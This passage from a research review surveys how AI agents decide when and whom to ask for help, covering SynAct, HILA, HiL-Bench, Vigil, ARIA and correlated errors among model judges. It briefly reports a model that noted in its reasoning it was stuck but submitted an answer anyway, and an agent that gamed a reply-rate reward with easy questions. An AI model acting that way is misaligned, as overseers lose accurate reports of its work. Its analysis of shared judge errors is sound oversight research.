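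4. It takes the highest-scoring decision from each task and sends the best of these to the expert in a single batch.
5. The expert writes a rule of two to four lines, plus a description of the mistake it prevents.

The table shows how the score differs from plain disagreement when four attempts take action A and four take action B.

| How the attempts end | Disagreement over the action | SynAct's score |
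|---|---|---|
| All eight end in X | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A leads to X or Y equally often, B to Y or Z | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| A always leads to X, B always to Y | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The system doesn't need to be told which outcome is correct, so it can learn from tasks that the agent fails every time, as long as the agent fails in different ways. In a crafting game, 20 of the 49 decisions that SynAct selected for one model came from such tasks. The expert's rule for that game included checking that all ingredients are in the inventory before trying to craft, and never repeating a command more than twice in a row.

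SynAct keeps the rule in the agent's instructions and leaves the weights unchanged. The agent first tries a new task without the rule. If it fails, the same model checks whether the failure matches the expert's description, and if so, the agent tries again with the rule. This keeps the rule from interfering with tasks the agent can already do, but it requires a way to detect failure, which the benchmarks provided in the experiments.

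Liu, Li and Klinkner tested SynAct on four benchmarks with four small or medium-sized models. One round of expert advice raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points on average. They also report a gain of 11.7 points from the best of ten rounds, but they chose that round by its test score, which inflates the result. Four other methods that turn experience into instructions, using the same expert, each gained at most 1 point on average. Much of SynAct's advantage came from the second attempt. With the same failure check and retry, two of these other methods gained 4.6 and 5.0 points, compared with 8.2 for SynAct in the same settings.

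The evidence that SynAct asks better questions is mixed. In an early experiment, SynAct gained 12.5 points, compared with 8.2 for random selection, 6.9 for a rule based on success and 6.8 for disagreement. In the final experiment, which covered twice as many settings, all four gained between 6.6 and 7.6 points after one round, with no reliable difference between them. Liu, Li and Klinkner explain that when one kind of mistake dominates, almost any selection will show it to the expert. Selection seems to matter more when the agent consults the expert about individual tasks as they arise. In that case, SynAct or a version that also used the learned rule did best in 15 of 16 settings. A builder who only wants a general rule from an expert could reasonably start with randomly chosen decisions.

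In all these tests, a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, stood in for the human expert. One batch ran to about 27,000 characters, which the researchers think a person could read in minutes, but they did not test whether a person would write an equally good rule. The quality of the expert matters. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the expert, the average gain on the tasks that reached a retry fell from 8.8 points to 4.9. In one setting, Sonnet wrote a rule recommending the mistake that the evidence showed should be avoided. The rule did no harm only because the check never matched it to a failure.

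Under SynAct, nothing prompts a question when the agent makes the same error on all eight attempts. This is a serious gap because most of the best model's mistakes in Mehta's tests were of this kind.

### Learning when to defer

An agent can also learn from experience when to ask and when to act. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes HILA, a system in which several agents work on the same problem over a few rounds. In each round, every agent endorses another agent's answer, writes a new one, or defers to an expert. During training, an agent receives a reward for a correct answer, minus a small penalty for writing a new answer or a larger one for deferring. Suppose the reward is 1, the penalty for deferring is 0.1, and the expert is right 90% of the time. Deferring then earns 0.8 on average, so the agent should defer only when its chance of being right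 by endorsing an answer is below 80%.

When an agent defers, the system also trains it on the expert's solution, so the answer stays in its weights. The expert was again a model, GPT-4o-mini. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AMC) and general knowledge (MMLU). Each cell gives the accuracy followed by the share of decisions in which an agent deferred.

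| Training | GSM8K | AMC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2%, 29% | 33.3%, 24% | 68.3%, 19% |
| When to defer | 88.4%, 26% | 32.5%, 20% | 70.5%, 15% |
| When to defer, and the expert's solutions | 89.9%, 17% | 35.8%, 12% | 73.6%, 5% |

The best rival systems, which had no expert to call on, scored 84.9%, 20.5% and 69.9%. HILA had most of its lead on both mathematics tests before any training, so the lead came largely from access to a stronger model. Learning when to defer mainly reduced the number of questions, while learning from the replies reduced it further and raised accuracy. The model also improved when it worked alone, from 72.8% to 82.1% on GSM8K, which shows that it retained something from the answers.

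However, HILA's reward covers only the answer to the current problem. This is equivalent to setting n = 1 in the earlier formula, even though HILA keeps every reply. An agent trained this way has no incentive to ask a question that would barely help now but would help on a hundred later problems.

### Asking real experts for help

In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) tested their system, AHCE, by having ten experienced Minecraft players each help an agent through 15 tasks in the game. The agent often got stuck when it needed stone, wandering the surface because it didn't know that the best way to find stone is to dig down.

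In AHCE, the agent can call the player as a tool. It first tries to correct itself, and asks for help after failing at a step more than three times in a row. A separate language model then questions the player and turns the replies into a plan. The researchers trained this model on general questions that require combining several facts, without any Minecraft material. The model therefore learned how to use an expert's answers, but the agent still decides when to ask by a fixed count of failures.

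| Hard tasks | Success rate | Player's time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10% | none |
| Player reads the agent's log and gives advice | 68% | 310 seconds |
| AHCE, with its larger questioning model | 82% | 79 seconds |

Questioning the player well cut the burden of helping by about three-quarters. On medium tasks, AHCE raised the success rate from 64% to 96%.

Wang and colleagues also varied how many times the agent had to fail before asking. For a stone pickaxe, a hard task, raising the limit from one failure to three cut the player's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, the success rate fell sharply. For a wooden sword, which is easier to make, the success rate stayed at 100% up to a limit of five. A single fixed limit therefore makes the agent ask too early on some tasks or too late on others. Counting failures also works only if the agent can tell that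 it has failed, as it can when a step times out.

The player's advice goes into the planner's instructions for the current task only. The researchers had removed the original agent's memory so that it could not reuse old solutions. This made the comparison cleaner, but players might have to explain digging down again on another task. If an agent kept the advice, those 79 seconds could help with every later task that needed stone.

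### Learning when to stop asking

An agent often needs several answers before it can act, and it has to recognise when it has enough. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, taught a model to do this using records of 2,000 conversations between pharmacists and patients. For each turn of a conversation, their method, Learn-to-Ask, uses a language model to list the important facts that the pharmacist later obtained. If the list is empty, the right decision is to stop asking. Otherwise it is to continue, and a good question seeks a fact on the list.

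Leaving aside an adjustment for format and length, the reward for each turn is

R = Rₛ × (1 + β × Rₐ)

Rₛ is 1 if the model correctly decides whether to stop, and 0 otherwise. Rₐ rates the question as 0, 0.5 or 1, and β sets how much that rating counts. Because the two parts are multiplied, even an excellent question scores zero if it comes after the pharmacist would have stopped.

Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped on only 16% of the turns where it should have, so it kept questioning patients who had already told it everything important. After training with Learn-to-Ask, it stopped on 93% of them. It also became slightly more likely to stop too early, as its accuracy on turns where it should continue fell from 98% to 94%. The share of its questions that precisely targeted a missing fact rose from 13% to 41%. When the model was instead trained to imitate the pharmacists,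 it stopped correctly 74% of the time, but only 8% of its questions were precise. With a 32-billion-parameter model, imitation did nearly as well as Learn-to-Ask on stopping (87% against 88%), and the advantage of Learn-to-Ask was almost entirely in the questions.

Alibaba, the company behind the work, then used a model trained this way in a live service that recommends over-the-counter medicines. The model gathered complete information in 93% of cases. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in past data from a service run by people, but purchase rates are weak evidence of whether patients got the right medicine.

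The records involve real pharmacists and patients, but a language model graded the questions. The agent learns how to question patients, and uses each patient's answers only for that patient. It also learns the pharmacists' habits. They usually finished within three to five turns, and if a pharmacist forgot to ask about allergies, the training would still treat stopping at that point as correct.

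### Asking too often and not asking at all

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask when they should. The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential details in each. For example, a request for "quick pit stops" might not define "quick". The agent can question a language model playing a colleague, which supplies a detail if the question targets it and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

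The benchmark measures *precision*, the share of questions that target a missing detail, and *recall*, the share of missing details that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five missing details has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

On the database tasks, 55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's questions were relevant (precision), but it found only 14% of the gaps (recall). Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59% of the gaps, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these tasks, with 54% precision and 61% recall, but its figures fell to 26% and 35% on the programming tasks.

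Most of the gaps appear only after the agent starts working. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task but not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of what it needs to ask.

Agents have improved quickly since then. In the April paper, the best model solved 24% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. In early December, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, solving about 80%, and Claude Fable 5.2 solved 77%. The two sets of results may not be strictly comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the paper and 38% on the leaderboard, but the best score has doubled even from the higher figure. An agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task, so the leading models must now find far more of them. A high success rate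 alone does not show how many needless questions they asked.

HiL-Bench is also easier than the invoice problem in that the agent never has to decide whether a 5% risk justifies an interruption. By design, agents can hardly ever guess the missing details, so once an agent notices a gap, a well-aimed question is always worth asking.

Training can improve this skill, but the reward determines how readily the model takes up people's time. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Both precision and recall improved, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. With those numbers, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap, and a further reward for the share of gaps found lowers that threshold. A builder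 whose experts are busy would need a larger penalty. PLDA, the image-recognition method described earlier, similarly trades off the number of questions against accuracy.

An agent can ask too often, or it can fail to ask, either because it is confident or because it ignores its own doubts. Each failure leaves different traces in the agent's logs:

| Failure | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Asking too often | Repeated or very broad questions; questions that the agent's own files answer; questions that continue after it has what it needs; replies that do not change its next action |
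| Wrong but confident | Few or no questions; the right tool used with wrong settings; specific values that appear in none of the agent's sources |
| Unsure but silent | Reasoning that admits the agent is stuck, followed by a finished answer |

The GPT models in the April tests mostly failed because they were overconfident. On database tasks, 73–93% of their tool-use failures involved the right tool with the wrong settings, and giving them the option to ask changed little. Claude Opus 4.6 more often identified that it had a problem. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Instructing an agent to ask whenever it notes that it is stuck might help in such cases, but it wouldn't help an agent that is confident and wrong.

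Outside a benchmark, nobody has a list of the missing details, so a builder can measure precision from the logs but not recall. To estimate recall, a person has to check a random sample of the tasks on which the agent asked nothing. At two minutes each, checking 100 tasks would take a little over three hours. The check would also give an estimate of p, the error rate the agent needs for its calculation.

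## Getting usable answers from people at work

An agent that has chosen a question still has to get somebody to answer it. Real people ignore questions that are confusing, tedious or hard to answer, so an agent that chooses questions only for what it would learn from them can get few replies. The theory of active learning leaves out this problem because it treats the labeller as an oracle that always answers.

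### Asking strangers about their photos

The largest published field test of this problem appears to be an experiment on Instagram. Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, describe an agent that spent eight months posting questions under people's photos, such as "What kind of bird is this?". It used the replies to train a model that answers questions about pictures. The agent chose its questions to maximise a reward with two parts:

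R = α × R_interaction + (1 − α) × R_knowledge

R_knowledge is high when the model is unsure of the answer. R_interaction is the estimated chance that the question will get an informative reply. The agent learns to estimate this from how people responded to its earlier questions. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. The table uses invented scores to show how α changes the choice among three questions.

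| Question | R_interaction | R_knowledge | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.5 | Reward, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the shirt? | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| What kind of bird is this? | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Are these tools for a left-handed or a right-handed person? | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.05 |

With α = 0 the agent does ordinary active learning and asks about the tools, a question hardly anybody will answer. With α = 1 it asks about the shirt, which it can already nearly recognise. The middle setting narrowly favours the bird. Multiplying the two scores would separate the questions more clearly (0.24 for the bird and 0.045 for the tools), because the model learns nothing about the picture from a question that nobody answers.

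The agent that used both rewards asked 236,000 questions and received about 70,000 answers. The share of its questions that got informative replies rose from 22% to 33%, and its accuracy on a separate set of questions about social media pictures rose from 18.13% to 39.44%. The active-learning agent asked about 275,000 questions but received only about 30,000 answers. Its questions became longer and harder, its reply rate ended at 12.3%, and its accuracy levelled off at 31.4%. The two agents improved by about the same amount for the same number of answers, so the first agent did better because more people answered it.

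A third agent, rewarded only for replies, had the highest reply rate but learned little. It drifted to questions that people find easy, such as the time of day or the colour of a shirt. Its reward did not account for whether it already had enough answers of this kind, so it kept collecting them, and the model became fitted to times and colours. A workplace agent would have the same incentive if engineers judged it by how often colleagues respond.

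The fourth agent used both rewards but built its questions word by word, without a learned model of how people phrase them. It produced so much nonsense that the researchers stopped it when its reply rate fell to 6%.

The successful agent came to ask more about materials, colours and whether something was in the picture, and less about counts, actions and reasons. When Krishna and colleagues paid people to reword the questions without changing their intent, only 37% got replies, so better wording could have added about four percentage points. Disclosing that the agent was an AI made no statistically detectable difference.

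The experiment predates current models, which can already recognise much of what this agent had to ask about. Its findings about people are more likely to last, but they don't transfer directly to an office. The agent could ask each of many strangers one question, while a workplace agent asks the same few colleagues repeatedly. Strangers can also show that a question is unwelcome by ignoring it, but an employee who feels obliged to respond may send a hasty answer. A high reply rate at work could therefore hide both the burden on colleagues and a decline in the quality of their answers.

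### Asking the user what was meant

When CML, the chatbot that turns typed commands into software actions, misunderstands a user, it has to ask that user, because no one else knows what the command meant. *Building an Application Independent Natural Language Interface* (Mazumder, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the original version, which first asks whether its match is right and takes silence as a "yes". If the user says no, CML offers its list of possible meanings, which can cover every action in the application. Once the user picks one, CML also confirms the details, such as which block to move. If nothing fits after a fixed number of rephrasings, it gives up and learns nothing.

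Recognising the right action in a list takes the user less effort than explaining what was wrong, and the choice gives CML an unambiguous label. If a user ignores a wrong match, CML learns nothing from it but also stores nothing false, because it adds a wording only after somebody has picked an action. Showing the full list is practical only for small applications, though. One of the test applications had seven actions, but a program with hundreds would need a reliable shortlist.

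Five graduate students wrote the test commands, 313 for arranging coloured blocks and 206 for designing a web page. With one of its matching methods, learning raised CML's accuracy from 67.7% to 68.7% on the blocks (three more correct commands) and from 80.6% to 84.0% on the web page (seven more). Mazumder and colleagues point out that few of the commands resembled the ones CML had just learned, so it had little chance to benefit. Mazumder and Liu (2022), in *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*, argue that assistants with many users, such as Alexa and Siri, could become very knowledgeable by learning even a tiny amount from each. That is plausible, but a test with commands from five students can't confirm it.

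### Learning from answers people already give

Support staff answer questions all day, and an agent can learn from those answers without asking any of its own. Liu, He and Zhang (2026), in *Help Without Being Asked*, describe Vigil, an agent that does this on Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud platform. Vigil joins a support conversation when a human analyst takes over. It answers any customer question that it judges to be within its scope, on a card that marks the answer as automated, cites sources and has an "Accept" button. It then learns from what happens next:

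- If Vigil had no answer, it extracts the analyst's solution and stores it as a question and answer.
- If the customer or analyst clicks "Accept", it stores its own answer.
- If nobody clicks, a second AI agent reads the rest of the conversation. It keeps the knowledge behind the answer if the analyst agrees or the subject doesn't come up again, revises it if the analyst's answer differs slightly, and deletes it if the answer was wrong.

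Vigil also reads any documents that people link to in the conversation.

Between March 2025 and January 2026, Vigil processed 131,433 support conversations, stored 272,325 pieces of knowledge and gave 136,234 answers. In one of those months, 40.5% of conversations included at least one answer from Vigil after the analyst had joined. One day in June 2025, a host machine failed and an analyst told a customer how to move the service to another machine by hand. When a second customer reported the same failure later that day, Vigil supplied the workaround before an analyst had replied.

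Liu, He and Zhang measured Vigil's accuracy on a sample of 300 conversations without sensitive data. With the model used in the live service, 59.1% of its answers were correct. Without the review of unaccepted answers, the figure was 40.9%, and without any learned knowledge it was 15.4%. The last comparison makes Vigil look better than a comparison with a well-kept manual knowledge base would have, because the 15.4% version had no company knowledge. If about 41% of all Vigil's answers were wrong, it gave customers and analysts roughly 56,000 wrong answers.

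People checked only some of Vigil's work. For the 300 conversations, analysts marked which messages Vigil should have answered and whether its unaccepted answers were correct. Accepted answers automatically counted as correct, and a language model did the final grading. In the live service, Vigil can use an entry without a person's approval. At one minute per entry, checking everything it stored would have taken about 4,500 hours.

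Vigil has no "reject" button because a rejection could mean anything from a factual error to a broken link. Its designers also found that busy users overlook the "Accept" button, and that early versions that relied on clicks discarded good knowledge. The review agent solves that problem by reading the later conversation, but its treatment of silence is a weak point. It keeps an entry when a customer drops the subject, which could mean that the customer was satisfied or gave up on a wrong answer.

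An answer that is correct for one customer can also be wrong for the next. In July 2025, Vigil learned that changing how the file name was encoded could fix a certain file-upload error. It gave that advice to a second customer with the same error message, who did not accept it because the cause this time was a bug in a particular version of the software. The review agent then added the distinction between the two causes to the entry. An analyst writing for one customer has no reason to state when the advice applies, so an agent that reuses it has to work that out or ask.

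### Asking for more than a verdict

Watching conversations takes little effort from people, but the agent gets only what they happen to write. An agent that asks can request the correct answer, the rule behind it or an explanation. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the difference with ARIA, an agent that TikTok Pay uses to check whether a customer is the same person as someone on a watchlist. ARIA makes a preliminary decision and then answers a set of questions about its own reasoning. If it is then less than highly confident, it asks a compliance expert for help and includes those questions and answers so the expert can see where it is stuck.

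The test used 11,846 real cases, of which only 156 were true matches. With 100 questions allowed, ARIA found 130 of the matches. When it could ask only for "match" or "no match" labels, it found 124 and raised about 330 more false alarms. Unlike a label, an explanation can apply to many cases beyond the one ARIA asked about.

An experiment in a simulated bank gave a similar result. In *Learning on the Job: Continual Learning from Deployment Feedback for Frozen-Weights Agents*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company that makes memory software, let an agent try each of 97 customer-service tasks four times. When the agent was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory. When it was also shown the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the figure was 2.6 times. But the agent then retried the same task,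 so part of the gain came from remembering answers. The corrections were also always right, whereas a busy colleague would sometimes be wrong.

People's actions can be a useful check on their stated preferences. In a pilot at Airbnb, support staff compared pairs of suggested replies to customers and recorded whether they would use them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Agent-in-the-Loop* that training a model on the clearly preferred replies raised its helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but made its citations less accurate. When they kept only the preferred replies that staff had also adopted, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but citations became more accurate than before. A person may prefer a reply for its tone but not send it because it relies on the wrong policy.

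These results suggest that a workplace question should be short, concern one decision, show what the agent has already worked out, and offer choices where the likely answers are known. It should allow "none of these" and "I don't know", so that people don't have to guess. The agent should also ask which situations the answer applies to, but only if it expects to reuse the answer, because that question takes more effort, as the "why" questions on Instagram did.

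### Whom to ask, and when

Whom an agent should ask depends on the kind of answer it needs. A user is the authority on what their own command meant, but not on the company's refund policy. Instagram users were good sources because they usually knew what they had photographed, though one who described a counter as marble said they weren't certain because someone else had designed it. ARIA sends its questions to compliance staff because they know the screening rules. If two experts give contradictory advice, it can send the conflict back to them instead of choosing for itself.

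Asking people immediately gets a fresher answer than asking later, but it interrupts their work. Zhao and colleagues compared the two options on about 2,000 Airbnb cases. Staff recorded four things about each case, either while dealing with the customer or afterwards. Human and AI reviewers then checked whether each record agreed with what the staff member had told the customer.

| What staff recorded | Median time | Agreement if recorded during the case | Agreement if recorded afterwards |
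|---|---|---|---|
| Which suggested reply was better | 1.3 minutes | 67% | 67% |
| Whether they would use it, and why | 1.0 minutes | 75% | 75% |
| Which documents were relevant | 1.9 minutes | 95% | 95% |
| What information was missing | 1.6 minutes | 76% | 64% |

The delay harmed only the missing information. The two replies and the documents can still be on the screen an hour later, but the staff member can easily forget what they had to supply from memory. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend recording missing information immediately where customers can wait a little, and recording the rest after the reply.

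An agent can also hold its questions and corrections for a scheduled update. *ESCROW* (2026) describes a system for company workflows that collects reviewers' notes, their overrides and company policy changes between updates. A language model separates feedback it can turn into repeatable test cases from general advice, which the system attaches to the relevant skill as background. Batching lets colleagues choose when to respond and lets the agent merge questions that have the same answer.

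The delay is a problem when knowledge is urgent. If Vigil had updated only once a week, it could not have passed on the workaround for the failed machine that same day. An agent can sensibly ask at once about facts that people will soon forget or that somebody else needs today, and batch its other questions.

### Consent to being a source of lessons

A Stanford ethics board approved the consent procedure for the Instagram experiment. Every question began with "We are a computer science research project", and the account's profile repeated it. Paid workers checked each question before it appeared and rejected any that might offend. Forty-eight hours later, the researchers sent the photo's owner a private message, whether or not that person had replied. The message explained that the answers would help train an AI agent and told people how to withdraw theirs.

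Even with this procedure, people learned exactly what their answers were for only after giving them, though they could ignore the question without penalty. Volcano Engine analysts cannot opt out like this, because their job is to solve customers' problems, and Vigil can learn from every solution they give. The papers on Vigil and on the Airbnb pilot do not describe asking staff whether their work could be used this way.

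Learning from conversations also affects customers' privacy. Liu, He and Zhang kept sensitive conversations out of their accuracy test, partly because some of the models belonged to outside companies. The live agent, however, builds its knowledge from all the conversations it joins, and can use what it learned from one customer to answer another. It is instructed to leave passwords, account details and email addresses out of its answers. This protects against obvious leaks, but the model still has to recognise everything a customer would want kept private.

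A workplace version of the Instagram safeguards would tell employees in advance what the agent records, who can see it and whether managers can use it to assess them. It would also let them mark a conversation as off limits. For employees to be able to withdraw what they taught the agent, it has to record which lessons came from whom. ARIA stores each piece of advice as a separate entry with a date and a source, so its operators could find and remove one. Removing a person's contribution from a model's weights would be much harder.

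### Who does the teaching

In the Airbnb pilot, 40 support staff each annotated about 11 cases a day. That is roughly an hour of work per person at the median times in the table, and nearly three hours at the mean times, which a minority of very slow cases pull up. Zhao and colleagues report that these staff remained about as productive as coworkers who did no annotation, perhaps because choosing a reply and finding the right policy were already part of their job. But at that rate, 40 people would reach the pilot's total of just over 5,000 cases in less than three weeks, so the study can't show whether they would keep up the pace for a year. Zhao and colleagues warn of fatigue and suggest rotating the work.

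The work did produce better models. The share of useful documents among the system's top eight search results rose from 35.7% to 41.0%, compared with 39.4% after training on labels collected separately from live work. Updates took weeks instead of three months. However, an automatic filter discarded 34.5% of the examples intended for the model that writes replies. The filter improved the results, so discarding them was probably right, but staff had spent time on labels that were never used to train that model. Zhao and colleagues propose asking staff for less in future. The questions would be quick and optional, skipped by default, and focused on cases where the system is uncertain or its sources disagree.

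Writing the answers down once also reduces repeated questions. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes how Yahoo, which has about 2,000 engineers, rewrote internal documents as skills that AI agents can use. Every change must pass a quality review, and the skills then reach every engineer's AI sessions by default. This moves the work of teaching from whoever is interrupted to the people who write and review the skills. They need time for it too, but a manager can plan that time more easily than scattered interruptions.

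The people who teach an agent do not always benefit from it. A CML user who corrects the chatbot is better understood next time, and an analyst whose solution Vigil learns may not have to type it again. TikTok's compliance experts have less to gain, because their answers could reduce the need for their work. Checking a case from scratch takes them about 12 minutes, so the 11,846 cases in the test would take nearly 2,400 hours. With 1,000 questions, ARIA found 139 of the 156 watchlist matches and raised about 2,300 false alarms. If experts spent 12 minutes on every question and every case ARIA flagged, they would need about 690 hours, although 17 people on the watchlist would get through.

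Such savings could mean that the company needs fewer experts. He and colleagues acknowledge the risk that some staff will lose their jobs and that the rest will lose skill as they handle fewer difficult decisions. That would eventually harm the agent too, since it depends on these experts to correct it.

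## Taking labels from other agents and judging how far to trust a label

An agent can interrupt its human colleagues less by putting some of its questions to another AI agent, which answers in seconds at any hour. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) note in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that models already grade benchmarks, filter training data, supply rewards and monitor deployed systems.

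A model lacks some things a good colleague has. It doesn't know local facts, so it can't tell the hotel robot that the new guest is called David unless it can see the bookings. It isn't accountable, whereas a compliance officer who clears the wrong customer has to answer for it. It may also make the same mistakes as the asking agent. Kaymak and colleagues considered using a vision-language model to help label unfamiliar pictures, but left the idea for later because such a model "cannot guarantee correctness". People can't guarantee it either, so the agent needs a way to judge how far to trust each label.

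Another model can stand in for an expert, as in the SynAct tests, or judge whether an attempt succeeded, as in FIND. Agents can also learn from their peers. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that rewrite their own harness. In each round the system picks two agents, favouring those that solve many tasks and, to a lesser degree, those that solve unusual ones. Both receive a shared record that contains, for each of them, the changes it has made to its own code, a task it failed, the log of that attempt and the test result. Each agent then decides what to change in itself.

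The best of these agents solved 71.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The best agent from a comparison system, which produced as many agents but let each learn only from its own ancestors, solved 56.7%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the figures were 88.3% and 68.3%. Of nine especially useful tools that agents in the two systems came up with, the best sharing agent ended up with eight and the best isolated agent with five. Sharing agents repaired a planted bug in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for isolated agents, but only the sharing agents had a healthy peer to learn from.

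In this system, agents get ideas from their peers and labels from the benchmark's tests, so if an agent copies a bad idea, the mistake will show up in its test score. There is no such test for a peer's answer about a company's refund policy, so the agent has to rely on what it knows about the labeller or ask several labellers and compare their answers.

### Combining several labels

Suppose three labellers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

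0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If the three are copies that share every error, the second and third add nothing.

| Labellers | Majority is right | How often all three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| Copies | 80% | 100% | 80% |

The last column matters most to an agent that treats agreement as proof. Agreement is strong evidence when the labellers are independent, but labellers that are copies add no evidence beyond the first answer.

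Real models fall between these extremes. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the share that both accept is 4% when their errors are independent and 20% when their errors are identical. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.25 for models' written answers. At that correlation, both models accept 8% of false claims, twice the share for independent errors.

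### How far models share their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of that excess is unsurprising because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but the labeller and the learner are both more likely to choose those answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

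Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates more accurate ones. It overrates the less accurate models because it marks their errors as correct whenever it would have made the same errors.

Asking more models therefore helps much less than the arithmetic for independent labellers suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is approximately

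n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, n is 2.2, and at that correlation no number of extra judges could raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%), whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

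*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result in law. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

Models from different companies can still make similar errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models by reading their judgments from their internal activity. With one method of reading, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Accuracy varied so much between models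 that it mattered more than family. A builder adding a second labeller should therefore give its accuracy priority over who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The agent asks each model separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both must be wrong once, so two models that both do this share an error. In the written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, as many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could show that at least 11% were. The check misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

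### Estimating reliability from agreement

An agent with no answer key can still estimate which labellers are reliable. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It starts with the majority answer to each question and scores every labeller against those answers. It then works out the answers again with more weight on the better labellers, and repeats the scoring and weighting until the results settle.

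A simple case shows why agreement can reveal accuracy at all. Suppose there are two possible answers and labellers i and j are right with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, whichever answer is true. If their errors are independent, they agree at a rate aᵢⱼ that satisfies

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

Three labellers form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If the labellers do better than chance, the equations have one solution. The table shows two worked cases. In the second, C is a copy of B.

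| Case | True accuracy of A, B, C | Agreement of A–B, A–C, B–C | Estimated accuracy of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90%, 80%, 70% | 74%, 66%, 62% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| C copies B | 90%, 70%, 70% | 66%, 66%, 100% | 66%, 100%, 100% |

In the second case, the method rates the two copies as perfect labellers and A, the best labeller, as the worst. An agent using these weights would ignore A whenever it disagreed with the copies, even though A is right far more often.

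Models aren't exact copies of one another, so the damage is milder in practice. Kohli found that Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the main dataset, worse than a majority vote. It did slightly better than the vote on one of three other datasets and about the same on the other two. Weighting the judges by their true accuracy barely helped, because the weights can't add information that the panel lacks.

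It is safer to measure each labeller's accuracy on questions that people have already answered. By mixing 100 of these into its ordinary questions, an agent can measure an accuracy of 80% to within about eight percentage points. It needs a separate set for each kind of question, since a model that answers tax code questions well may get the company's refund rules wrong.

### When an expert can only rule answers out

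Sometimes nobody available knows the right answer, but several people can each rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. A label that rules out an answer is called a *complementary label*. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy with such labels.

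Each question has K possible answers and there is one specialist for each. For every question, the system picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the one in that person's field. A "yes" supplies the right answer and a "no" rules one answer out. If q is the share of the ruled-out answers that the AI system avoided choosing, its estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

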